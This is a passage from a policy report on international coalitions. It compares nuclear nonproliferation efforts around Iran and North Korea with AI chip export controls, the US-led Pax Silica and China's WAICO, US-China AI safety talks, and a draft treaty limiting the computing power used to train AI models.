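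The United States and Iran reached a ceasefire in April and signed a memorandum in June. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reported that the memorandum called on Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, and that the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. The two countries missed their August 17 deadline for a final agreement. According to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026), the memorandum broke down over the Strait of Hormuz, which carried about a fifth of the world's oil before the war. Iran tried to control shipping through the strait, and the United States blockaded Iranian ports.

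By early December there were no serious talks. Lebanon24, citing Axios, reported that Iran wanted sanctions and the blockade lifted first and that Trump would not decide what to do before the new year. On December 5 Iran's foreign minister said that the June memorandum could still serve as a basis for talks, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). The uranium also remains in dispute. Iran shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia under the 2015 deal, but RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports that it now refuses to send any abroad.

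### What Washington and Beijing say together

The United States and China still agree in public that Iran should not have a bomb. After the presidents met in Beijing in May 2026, the White House said they had agreed on this and on the goal of removing North Korea's nuclear weapons. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi reaffirm shared goal of denuclearizing N. Korea* expressed doubt that China would put more pressure on North Korea, because it had enforced existing sanctions weakly.

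Trump and Xi met again in Washington in September, and each government published its own account of the meeting. The American account, as reported in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), was that Iran can never have a nuclear weapon. In Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), Iran "should honor its commitment" not to develop one. The Chinese wording is based on Iran's own promise and gives no one else a right to enforce it. It is also consistent with Iran's public position that it does not want a bomb. The White House said the leaders had discussed North Korea but did not say whether they still shared the goal of disarming it.

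On November 19, Trump met Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen. He spoke of a shared interest with China in keeping Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and he defended the war with Iran as a fight against proliferation. The three leaders promised a dialogue on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but their declaration set no date for it and did not mention the war, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). ABC News' *Trump China trip* (2026) reports that American and European officials have accused Russia and China of giving Iran satellite imagery and other intelligence, which both countries deny.

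The old coalition against Iran's program has shrunk to its Western members. On the day of the Shenzhen summit, the United States, Britain, France and Germany urged Iran to readmit inspectors to the damaged sites. EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026) reports that inspectors had visited only the Bushehr plant in the previous quarter.

### Was hostility to Tehran the main driver?

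In 2015, Gavin applied his general argument about American self-interest to Iran. In a passage that Maddux and Macdonald reproduce, he wrote that "the primary driver" of American efforts to stop Iran's program was not the regime's geopolitical goals, its ideology, or an American wish to provide security for the world.

American concern about an Iranian bomb predates American hostility to the Iranian government, which supports his argument. Before the 1979 revolution, Iran under the shah was an American partner, and Washington was negotiating to sell it reactors. The Ford and Carter administrations still insisted on a say over any reprocessing of the fuel, and Iklé's 1975 list of countries that might be next to acquire nuclear weapons included Iran.

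The 2015 Iran deal also supports Gavin's argument, because a government that mainly wanted to weaken Tehran would not have agreed to it. The deal left the regime in power, gave it access to frozen money and did little about its missiles or the armed groups it supported abroad. Critics in Washington attacked the deal for these reasons.

The Trump administration left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, and two weeks later Secretary of State Mike Pompeo made twelve demands, only three of which dealt directly with nuclear work. Most of the others concerned missiles, prisoners and Iran's conduct in the region. If the United States had cared only about preventing an Iranian bomb, giving up limits that were working would have made little sense, unless it expected to get stricter ones. Trump did argue that the limits would expire and leave Iran free to build a bomb.

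The attack of February 2026 is harder to interpret. The Omani announcement suggests that a nuclear agreement was within reach, but it was a mediator's description of a promise, and inspectors could not find the existing stockpile. Killing the supreme leader went beyond what was needed to destroy enrichment plants. But less than four months later the United States signed a memorandum with the surviving government, and the nuclear program was central to it. Hostility seems to have shaped what Washington would accept and how much force it would use more than Gavin's formula allows, though it did not create the objection to an Iranian bomb.

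The rival view is that states use this much force only against a hostile state's program, and the record of attacks supports it. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991. No government has bombed an ally's nuclear facilities. Kaplow's data on attacks fit the same pattern.

Gavin reasonably answers that a protector rarely needs to attack an ally to stop its nuclear program. In 1988, after a Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected with evidence of secret weapons work, the United States made Taiwan shut down its research reactor. It could do this without an attack because Taiwan depended on it. Friendly states that refuse to give way are a better test, and the rivalry explanation fits those cases better. Israel and Pakistan both kept their programs, and Washington never came close to attacking either.

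### Why Iran and not North Korea?

North Korea has been at least as hostile to the United States as Iran has, and its nuclear program went much further. It announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006. If either hostility or fear of new nuclear states were enough to cause an attack, North Korea should have been attacked before Iran.

| | Iran | North Korea |
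|---|---|---|
| Enemy of the United States since | 1979 | 1950 |
| Nuclear tests | None | Six, from 2006 to 2017 |
| Defense treaty with a nuclear power | None | China (1961), Russia (2024) |
| What it could quickly hit in a war | Israel, American bases, Gulf shipping | Seoul, within range of its artillery |
| American attacks | 2025 and 2026 | None since the Korean War |

The Clinton administration considered bombing North Korea's main nuclear site at Yongbyon in 1994, before North Korea had tested a weapon. It expected that a war could kill a very large number of people in and around Seoul, and it negotiated a freeze on North Korea's plutonium program instead. The freeze broke down after the October 2002 confrontation over uranium enrichment. Among U.S. allies, South Korea had strong reason to prevent a war on its own territory, while Israel wanted to attack Iran's program and did so in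 June 2025, before the United States did.

Gavin's argument explains why American governments of both parties kept opposing North Korea's weapons, and the hostile-state view explains why they never reached a quiet understanding with it like the one they had with Israel. Neither explains why the United States bombed Iran and not North Korea, which depended more on the risks of attacking each country than on either motive.

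China's conduct also shows that a state can share a coalition's aim without doing all it can to achieve it. China voted for sanctions on North Korea but never enforced them hard enough to threaten the regime. Petrovics attributes this to fear that the regime might collapse and send refugees across the border. China could therefore oppose North Korea's nuclear weapons but consider a collapse worse.

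The different treatment of Iran and North Korea may encourage the spread of nuclear weapons that the coalitions were meant to prevent. In May 2018 Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran, which had no bomb, and five weeks later he met the leader of North Korea, which had one. The United States has since attacked Iran twice, while Iran still had no weapon. Other governments may conclude that the dangerous period is before the first nuclear test, and that a country should either get through it quickly or not start a program.

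## AI supply-chain coalitions and China

A government can slow another country's nuclear program by denying it uranium, plutonium and the machines that process them. Frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) depends in a similar way on advanced chips, because developers train these models on tens of thousands of chips or more at once. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but chips are physical goods that very few companies can make. Nvidia in the United States designs most of the chips used for AI, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only one that sells the machines that print their finest circuits. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* calls those machines a bottleneck. Control over chips has limits, though, because anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it.

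Since 2022 the United States has used its position in this supply chain to hold China back. It also briefly tried to limit nearly every country, before it began building a coalition around the supply chain in 2025.

### The controls of October 2022

On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department began requiring licenses to sell China the most advanced AI chips or the equipment to make them. The official reason was military, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *National Security Fact Sheet* (2024) later explained that commercial technology can modernize armies and "tip the balance of power in war". That could be true of any country's army, but the 2022 rule singled out China's. Three weeks before the rule, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. He was describing a race with competitors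 and did not argue that the technology was too dangerous to spread.

The 2022 controls would have achieved little if Dutch and Japanese toolmakers had taken over the sales American companies lost, much as rival reactor sellers once threatened to undercut nuclear safeguards. Washington therefore pressed both governments to adopt similar rules, and they agreed privately in January 2023. It had leverage because many foreign machines contain American parts or software, which allows Washington to claim authority over their sale. Washington acted first and the other two followed months later, although the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, describes the 2022 controls as coordinated with them. In 2024 Washington pressed both governments again, to end the servicing of machines that China had already bought.

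Neither Japan nor the Netherlands named China in its export rules. Japan required licenses for 23 kinds of equipment whatever the destination, but made them easier to get for exports to 42 friendly countries. The Dutch minister who announced her government's plan mentioned neither China nor ASML. The rules would still affect China far more than any other country, which fits a motive of rivalry with a particular state. However, the United States may have mattered more to both governments than China did.

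### A limit for the whole world

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Framework, which set terms for selling advanced AI chips to every country. It sorted them into three tiers:

1. The United States and 18 close allies could buy almost freely.
2. Most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), had a national cap of roughly 50,000 of the best chips through 2027. Companies and governments that met American security conditions could get more.
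3. China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other countries under American arms embargoes could expect a refusal.

The framework also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and the model cannot run without them.

The framework came closer than any other AI policy to a general limit on spread, because it put a ceiling on countries that Washington considered friends. But while the NPT let states that already had the bomb keep it, even if they were enemies of the United States, the framework gave its privileges to allies, most of which had no frontier AI developer, and put China, which had several, in the bottom tier.

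The caps also served the campaign against China, because smugglers can move chips there from friendly countries and Chinese companies can rent computing power abroad. But these risks do not explain all the terms. Even a company that had passed the strictest American security checks could place no more than 7 percent of its AI computing power in any one country of the middle tier. That limit makes sense only if Washington also wanted the largest data centers to stay in the United States and allied countries. The framework therefore reflected both rivalry with China and a wish to control who else could build frontier AI.

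The Trump administration withdrew the framework on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The Commerce Department said it would have burdened American companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The Atlantic Council reports that three of those countries, the UAE, India and Singapore, objected to the idea that Washington had to keep them at least a generation behind the frontier.

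American officials in the 1960s had also faced resentment from friendly countries, but they accepted it because they expected one new nuclear state to lead to others. Few officials in 2025 thought about chips this way. If a data center in Abu Dhabi made its neighbors want one too, American companies would sell more chips. Officials feared instead that buyers would turn to Chinese suppliers. A cap on chip sales to friendly countries could then strengthen China, the rival Washington most wanted to hold back.

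A further reason follows from Coe and Vaynman's point that neither superpower could have sustained the NPT's ban alone. The United States had no such understanding with China to support the AI framework, so China remained free to offer chips and models to anyone the United States turned away.

The framework was also easy for the new president to drop, because his outgoing predecessor had issued it as a regulation and no other government had promised anything under it. It might have lasted longer if the election had gone differently.

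The administration that withdrew the framework also loosened a control on China. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful AI chip, in return for a quarter of the revenue. Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative* reports that Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, defended such sales as part of keeping American technology in use worldwide. The sales suggest that Washington saw China as both a rival to hold back and a customer that might otherwise stop needing American chips.

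### Pax Silica

Helberg was also in charge of the new coalition. On December 12, 2025, the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington. In the text, reproduced in the Australian Department of Industry's *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), the signers promise to reduce "excessive dependencies", to act against "overcapacity and unfair dumping practices", and to cooperate in protecting sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control". The declaration sets no limits on anyone's AI and does not describe AI as dangerous. It names no country, though Western governments often make similar complaints about dependence and dumping when discussing China.

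The State Department's launch statement, quoted in LatestLY's *US forms Pax Silica with allies*, called Pax Silica a "positive-sum partnership" that was "not about isolating others". Helberg spoke more openly about China in the Philippines the following May. According to Daily Tribune's *US says AI supply chains now a hostage chain* (2026), he described a supply chain in which 90 percent of an input comes from one country as a "hostage chain", and complained that the AI industry depended on rare earths, gallium, germanium and graphite that China controlled.

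Even that speech is partly consistent with the official account. China has used its control of critical minerals to retaliate against American tariffs, so a government can want a second source of gallium without caring how good Chinese AI becomes. Reducing dependence on China and denying it technology are separate aims, and the December text is mostly about dependence.

A Carnegie Endowment article (2026) suggests that Pax Silica also has a commercial aim. It describes the coalition as the front end of an effort to promote the "American technology stack", meaning American products at every level from chips to AI models.

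Qatar and the UAE joined Pax Silica in January 2026, and India became the tenth signatory in February. Germany, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and the European Union had also signed by the end of a second summit in June, according to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan joins U.S.-led Pax Silica initiative*. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August. A separate statement on AI opportunity attracted 35 signatories.

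At the June summit Helberg said that governments "should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction". That month, however, the Commerce Department made the American developer Anthropic cut off every foreign national from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as The National reports. The order covered citizens of allies such as Japan as well as Chinese citizens, which could suggest a general fear of spread, but it is weak evidence of policy toward allies. The department's stated worry, according to Anthropic, was that someone might compromise the models and that they could fall into the wrong hands, which may have meant China's. The administration was also in a public feud with the company.

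### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China had proposed an organization of its own in July 2025. On July 16, 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with its headquarters there. The list published by RIA Novosti, the Russian state news agency, includes Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, Serbia, South Africa and nine other African countries, but no member of the G7 group of rich democracies. Eight more governments, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November WAICO had 38 founding members, and China became the first to ratify the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation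 Agreement* (2026).

President Xi said that the organization answered a call from the Global South, the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) listed commitment to multilateralism and a wish to close the digital divide among Beijing's reasons. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), the founding agreement follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes AI that is beneficial, safe and fair. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony. The next day he told the Shanghai conference that "Every nation needs a seat at the table", according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

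These aims are broad, and China's summary includes no limits on what members may build or sell, so WAICO is a body for cooperation rather than an arms control coalition. It could still help China in its rivalry with the United States. Xi used the launch to promote Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and countries that build their services on these models would rely less on American companies. Despite this promotion of open models, by August China was considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading models.

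The United States would have been unlikely to join anyway. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that the Trump administration opposed working with international governing bodies on any AI framework, though it was willing to coordinate with allies on some security threats.

### The warning against joining both

In August 2026 Reuters obtained a draft letter from the State Department to the 35 signatories of the statement on AI opportunity. According to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*, the draft urged them to "choose deliberately". It said that signing the Pax Silica Declaration was incompatible with membership in "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft did not mention China, but WAICO was the obvious example of such an initiative.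 An American official said "you can't have it both ways", according to Outlook Business' *China Or US?*.

The draft letter is the best private evidence so far of what Washington wants, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that Pax Silica isolates no one. Reuters interpreted it as an attempt to deprive China of resources in the race to build the best AI. The motive could also be more defensive, since a coalition that shares sensitive technology has reason to ask about its members' other loyalties. But WAICO's published aims do not require anyone to hand over American technology. The draft was also undated, and Reuters could not establish when the department intended to send it or whether the text might change first.

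The letter was mainly a response to Kazakhstan, the only country known to belong to both groups. (The Astana Times also named Qatar as a founder of WAICO, but Qatar is not on the RIA Novosti list.) RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* explains what Kazakhstan wanted from each. Its two national supercomputers run on Nvidia's H200, the chip Trump had agreed to sell to China, and waiting for an American export license delayed the first. An American company plans to supply 100,000 chips for a $10 billion data center project in the coal-mining city of Ekibastuz. China supplies other parts of Kazakhstan's AI industry. Membership in WAICO also offered a say in future standards and perhaps a regional office, according to The Astana Times' *Why Kazakhstan’s WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions* (2026).

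Kazakhstan has critical minerals that the United States wants, so Washington would lose something by expelling it. In late October, more than two months after the Reuters report, RUSI still described Kazakhstan as a member of both.

### Who are the "hostile actors"?

On November 15, 2026, the first ten members of Pax Silica signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the full text. Where the December declaration was mostly about dependence, this one is also about denial. It covers two things:

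- "Sensitive technologies" are the goods, software, materials and knowledge essential to AI supply chains whose theft, illicit transfer or acquisition by "hostile actors" would give those actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage over the signers. The term also covers technologies whose unauthorized transfer or misuse could endanger the signers' economies or security.
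- "Critical infrastructure" includes the ports, communications, energy systems and digital platforms on which those supply chains depend.

The declaration names no hostile actor and sets no limit on the signers' own AI. It uses the term "super intelligence", which the US administration has used for AI in general since September, although a footnote says that some signers mean artificial intelligence by it. The phrase about misuse comes closest to expressing fear of the technology itself, but it too concerns harm to the signers.

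On its own, the declaration's phrase "hostile actors" could mean Russia, Iran, criminal hackers or China, but the American government's other actions that day suggest that China is the main target. Tseng (2026), in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*, reports that the Commerce Department released a rule to stop companies based in China and other countries of concern from using advanced American chips through data centers in third countries. Unlike the rule, the declaration has no legal force and names no countries, which probably made it easier for governments that trade heavily with China to sign. Trump was also about to meet Xi in Shenzhen, where the two governments planned to discuss AI safety.

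Asked about the declaration the next day, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called AI a "shared asset of humanity" and objected to "exclusive groupings". VOA (2026) reports her reply alongside Washington's earlier assurance that it did not mean to isolate any one country. Pax Silica is exclusive, as Mao said. The United States chooses its partners, its draft letter would have required them to stay out of China's organization, and the group would lose much of its purpose if China joined. The sponsors of the test ban and the NPT, by contrast, wanted as many signatures as possible, including their opponents', because a rule cannot be universal without them.

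Pax Silica's closest Cold War precedent is CoCom, a committee through which the United States and its allies kept strategic technology from the Soviet bloc. CoCom's members closed it in 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, but the NPT's members made their treaty permanent a year later. If relations with China improved greatly, Pax Silica's members might still want more suppliers of minerals, but they would have less reason to deny China chips.

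### What the other members wanted

The American motive does not explain why the other nine signers joined. The table shows each one's place in the 2025 framework and what it brings to the coalition, according to the Atlantic Council.

| Signer | Tier in the 2025 framework | What it brings |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | First | Critical minerals |
| Britain | First | Chip design |
| Japan | First | Chip manufacturing |
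| South Korea | First | Chip manufacturing |
| India | Second | Engineers, mineral processing |
| Israel | Second | Chip design |
| Qatar | Second | Energy and capital |
| Singapore | Second | Communications links, a base for American companies |
| UAE | Second | Energy and capital |

Five of the nine had faced caps under the framework and now belong to the coalition's inner group. Members also get help buying American AI products. The Gulf states have money and electricity but make no advanced chips, so access to American technology is enough to explain why they signed, even if they do not share Washington's view of China.

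India had several reasons for joining. In a Carnegie article, Bhandari (2026) recalls a worry that India had missed a chance to work with like-minded countries when it was absent from the first declaration. NDTV points to India's hope of attracting investment and building its own chip industry. India also has a disputed border with China, so it may welcome a weaker China for its own sake.

Asia Times explains Japan's and South Korea's membership in Pax Silica as a way to please the Trump administration and gain approval for their own chip projects. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) emphasizes secure supplies and opportunities for European business. The Netherlands seems to have been more reluctant. It attended the first summit but declined to sign for months, despite repeated American requests.

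These are mostly public explanations, and governments have reasons to avoid offending either Washington or Beijing. Almost no records of their private reasoning are available. Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT, released its brief for the first summit but blacked out a passage under an exemption for material that could harm international relations.

Members that joined for commercial reasons may be less willing to accept commercial losses. The declaration commits its signers to little beyond setting up working groups. Their officials have discussed what those groups could deliver in the next six months, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026). If Washington asks them to enforce its chip rules against Chinese companies, governments that joined for investment will have to decide how much trade with China they would risk for that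 investment.

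## Talks and proposed treaties on the dangers of advanced AI

While the United States was organizing other countries to keep advanced chips from China, it was talking to China about the dangers of AI. The two governments have agreed to keep talking and to warn each other about serious incidents, but neither has agreed to limit what it builds. Two groups of researchers have drafted treaties that would impose limits, and whether any government would sign one depends on what it fears.

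### From Geneva to Mythos

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to start talks on AI when they met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. Their delegations met in Geneva the following May. According to participants who spoke to the Los Angeles Times, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal to restrict a capability as "a trap".

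They had some reason to, since the American chip controls were by then nineteen months old. Some Americans still want to use safety talks to slow China down. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, cite Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, who hopes for agreements that "would likely place some constraints on China's development of AI" and modest ones on American AI. MacCarthy and Schonander oppose this approach. They attribute the Geneva failure partly to who attended. Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted toward trade.

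In Peru that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither government made its restraint conditional on the other's. Each already thought human control was a good idea, so the statement is weak evidence that either would give up something it wanted.

The Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing the talks. Then, on April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown software flaws and that the company would not release the model publicly. Anthropic gave selected organizations access so they could repair their systems, and the program grew to 150 organizations in 15 countries. None was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a request from a Chinese think tank.

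Mythos alarmed both Beijing and Washington, for somewhat different reasons. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, one contributor wrote that Beijing feared American companies would build powerful hacking tools, deny them to China and leave Chinese networks exposed. This was more a fear of American AI than of AI in general. Officials in Washington talked about criminals and terrorists. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, said during the Beijing summit in May that the two governments would set up a protocol to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the strongest models. Lawder reported for Reuters that Bessent also thought it "of utmost importance" to stay ahead of China, and believed the American lead was why Beijing wanted to talk.

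China's foreign ministry confirmed on May 19 that the governments would hold a dialogue, but according to The Next Web the summit produced no signed text, working group or schedule on AI. A month later, Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" America faced on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

### What the presidents agreed in September and November

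Before Xi's visit to Washington in September, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that threatened national security. The presidents accepted the idea. In a fact sheet quoted by The Korea Times, the White House announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents. The Chinese account added that the two countries could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" and that AI must stay under human control.

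In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) quotes both accounts and concludes that the arrangement is not arms control, because it restrains neither country's AI and includes no verification or enforcement. She groups it with the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, voluntary steps by which rivals tried to keep misunderstandings from causing war. Rivals can want such a channel without fearing the technology itself or trusting each other. Two days before the next summit, EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that public statements left unclear who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert.

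Bessent hoped for more from the November meeting in Shenzhen, where he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before their release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the presidents met on November 19, American officials described agreements that went well beyond anything in writing.

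| Meeting | Published in writing | Described only in officials' remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Peru, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nothing further |
| Beijing, May 2026 | No signed text on AI | A protocol to keep the strongest models from non-state actors |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents | Trump's reluctance to add guardrails |
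| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Xi's appeal to guard against AI's risks and keep AI under human control | "Joint guardrails", and human involvement in major military action |

The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), attributes its sentence on AI to Xi rather than presenting it as an agreement between the two presidents. It does not mention military decisions. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He also said in the interview, carried in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The second version is much narrower, since a drone that picks its own target in a skirmish would break the first rule but perhaps not the second.

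VOA found no written statement from the meeting that included the military pledge, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how anyone would check compliance. Bessent may have described the conversation accurately, but a promise that only one side has reported, in two versions, commits China to little.

Trump told reporters that day that AI might be "too super", so he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

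Meanwhile, the rivalry over chips continued. The American rule against Chinese use of advanced chips in foreign data centers took effect on the day the presidents met. It requires licenses for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts American companies. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent's department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, so the department leading the safety talks was also tightening the controls that Chinese officials had complained about in Geneva. Guo Shan, an economist quoted in *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, thought the chance of safety talks had probably fallen because a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China had set American officials against each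 other and left Beijing unsure whom to talk to.

### Are the superpowers colluding?

In Coe and Vaynman's account of the NPT, Washington and Moscow quietly agreed to keep nuclear weapons from everyone else. Another possible interpretation of these talks is that the two leading AI powers are similarly agreeing to keep the strongest AI to themselves.

A few facts support this. Both governments want to keep powerful models from outsiders, and South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) names terrorists and criminal gangs as their common worry. Washington has limited Mythos 5, a later version of the April model, to approved American users, and China has considered limiting foreign access to some of its own leading models. Trump's words "the two of us" also fit. The day before, he had told Asian and Pacific leaders that he opposed "any form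 of globalist regulation" of AI, and he seemed to prefer an arrangement between two countries to one that all countries helped decide.

Terrorists and gangs are not states, so no third government loses anything when Washington and Beijing agree to keep AI models from them. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up plans to share nuclear weapons with their allies. Today the United States and China are each trying to sell AI to as many countries as they can, and they apply their harshest restrictions to each other. According to Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China can step back from the battle*, Chinese authorities have told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, while American authorities are moving to keep Chinese models out of government agencies and companies.

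Historians found much of the evidence for nuclear collusion only after archives opened, so a lack of documents proves little. But the visible conduct of Washington and Beijing looks like rivalry. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, might change this. If criminals used one to attack both countries, both governments would have a reason to restrict such models, which would hurt the countries that depend on them. At present, MacCarthy and Schonander advise Washington not to raise the subject, because nearly all of China's models are open and Beijing would suspect another attempt to hold it back.

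### The Paris Call and the UN

Other governments have started to act without waiting for the superpowers. On November 9, 2026, President Macron of France brought together leaders from Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone, along with AI executives and researchers. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the resulting Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, The Next Web reported that month. At least three governments whose leaders took part therefore did not sign. Neither did the United States, whose treasury secretary took part, nor China, Google or Meta.

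ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) sets out what the signers promised:

- Governments, developers and researchers will build a common framework for testing models, covering cyberattacks, nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. They will publish the results that are not sensitive.
- Developers will disclose their models' known risks, let qualified outsiders test them and have a way to shut them down.
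- Governments will open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

The French announcement included no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models.

Most of these promises apply to the signers' own companies and name no outside target, as one would expect if the signers feared the technology. But most of the signing governments have no frontier developer, so they gave up little by asking for more openness from companies that are mostly American. They may fear losing control of AI, or they may want some influence over an industry where they have almost none. Mistral, a French developer, also signed, so France at least accepted scrutiny of a company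 it has an interest in protecting.

Two weeks later, at a conference in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a "globally inclusive" framework for managing AI risks within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). He suggested starting with common safety standards, a system for assessing risks and minimum requirements for independent oversight (Digi24, *Șeful ONU cere un mecanism internațional pentru controlul riscurilor inteligenței artificiale*). Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026 and cannot oblige anyone to act. Unlike the UN's atomic energy commission of 1946, his proposal is not backed by an agreement between the leading powers, and Trump had rejected global regulation four days earlier.

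### A treaty led by Washington and Beijing

None of these efforts would stop anyone from building a more powerful system. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty that would do so. MIRI is an American nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to kill everyone if companies build it with current methods. Its paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes halting progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to make it safe.

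The United States and China would lead the coalition as the first members of an executive council, which could later admit other powerful states. The coalition would aim for worldwide membership. Scher and colleagues think a partial halt would not last. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without stopping others, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

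The limits depend on how much computing a developer uses to train a model, counted in basic arithmetic operations:

1. Training with more than 10²⁴ operations is illegal.
2. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ needs approval and monitoring.
3. Training with less than 10²² is free.

The upper limit is low. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the limit. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another on that scale.

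A good AI chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. At that rate, one chip would need 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, to reach the upper limit. A thousand chips would reach it in less than twelve days, and a hundred would pass the lower limit in a little over a day. Frontier developers use far more chips than that, so the authorities would have to find installations much smaller than today's leading data centers.

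Intelligence and police agencies would locate existing chips through supply records, electricity use, short-notice inspections and whistleblowers. Governments would gather the chips in monitored facilities, where inspectors could check whether the chips were running permitted models or training new ones. The coalition would also track new chips from the few factories that make them. Because Washington and Beijing distrust each other, each could run its own checks as well as rely on the common technical body.

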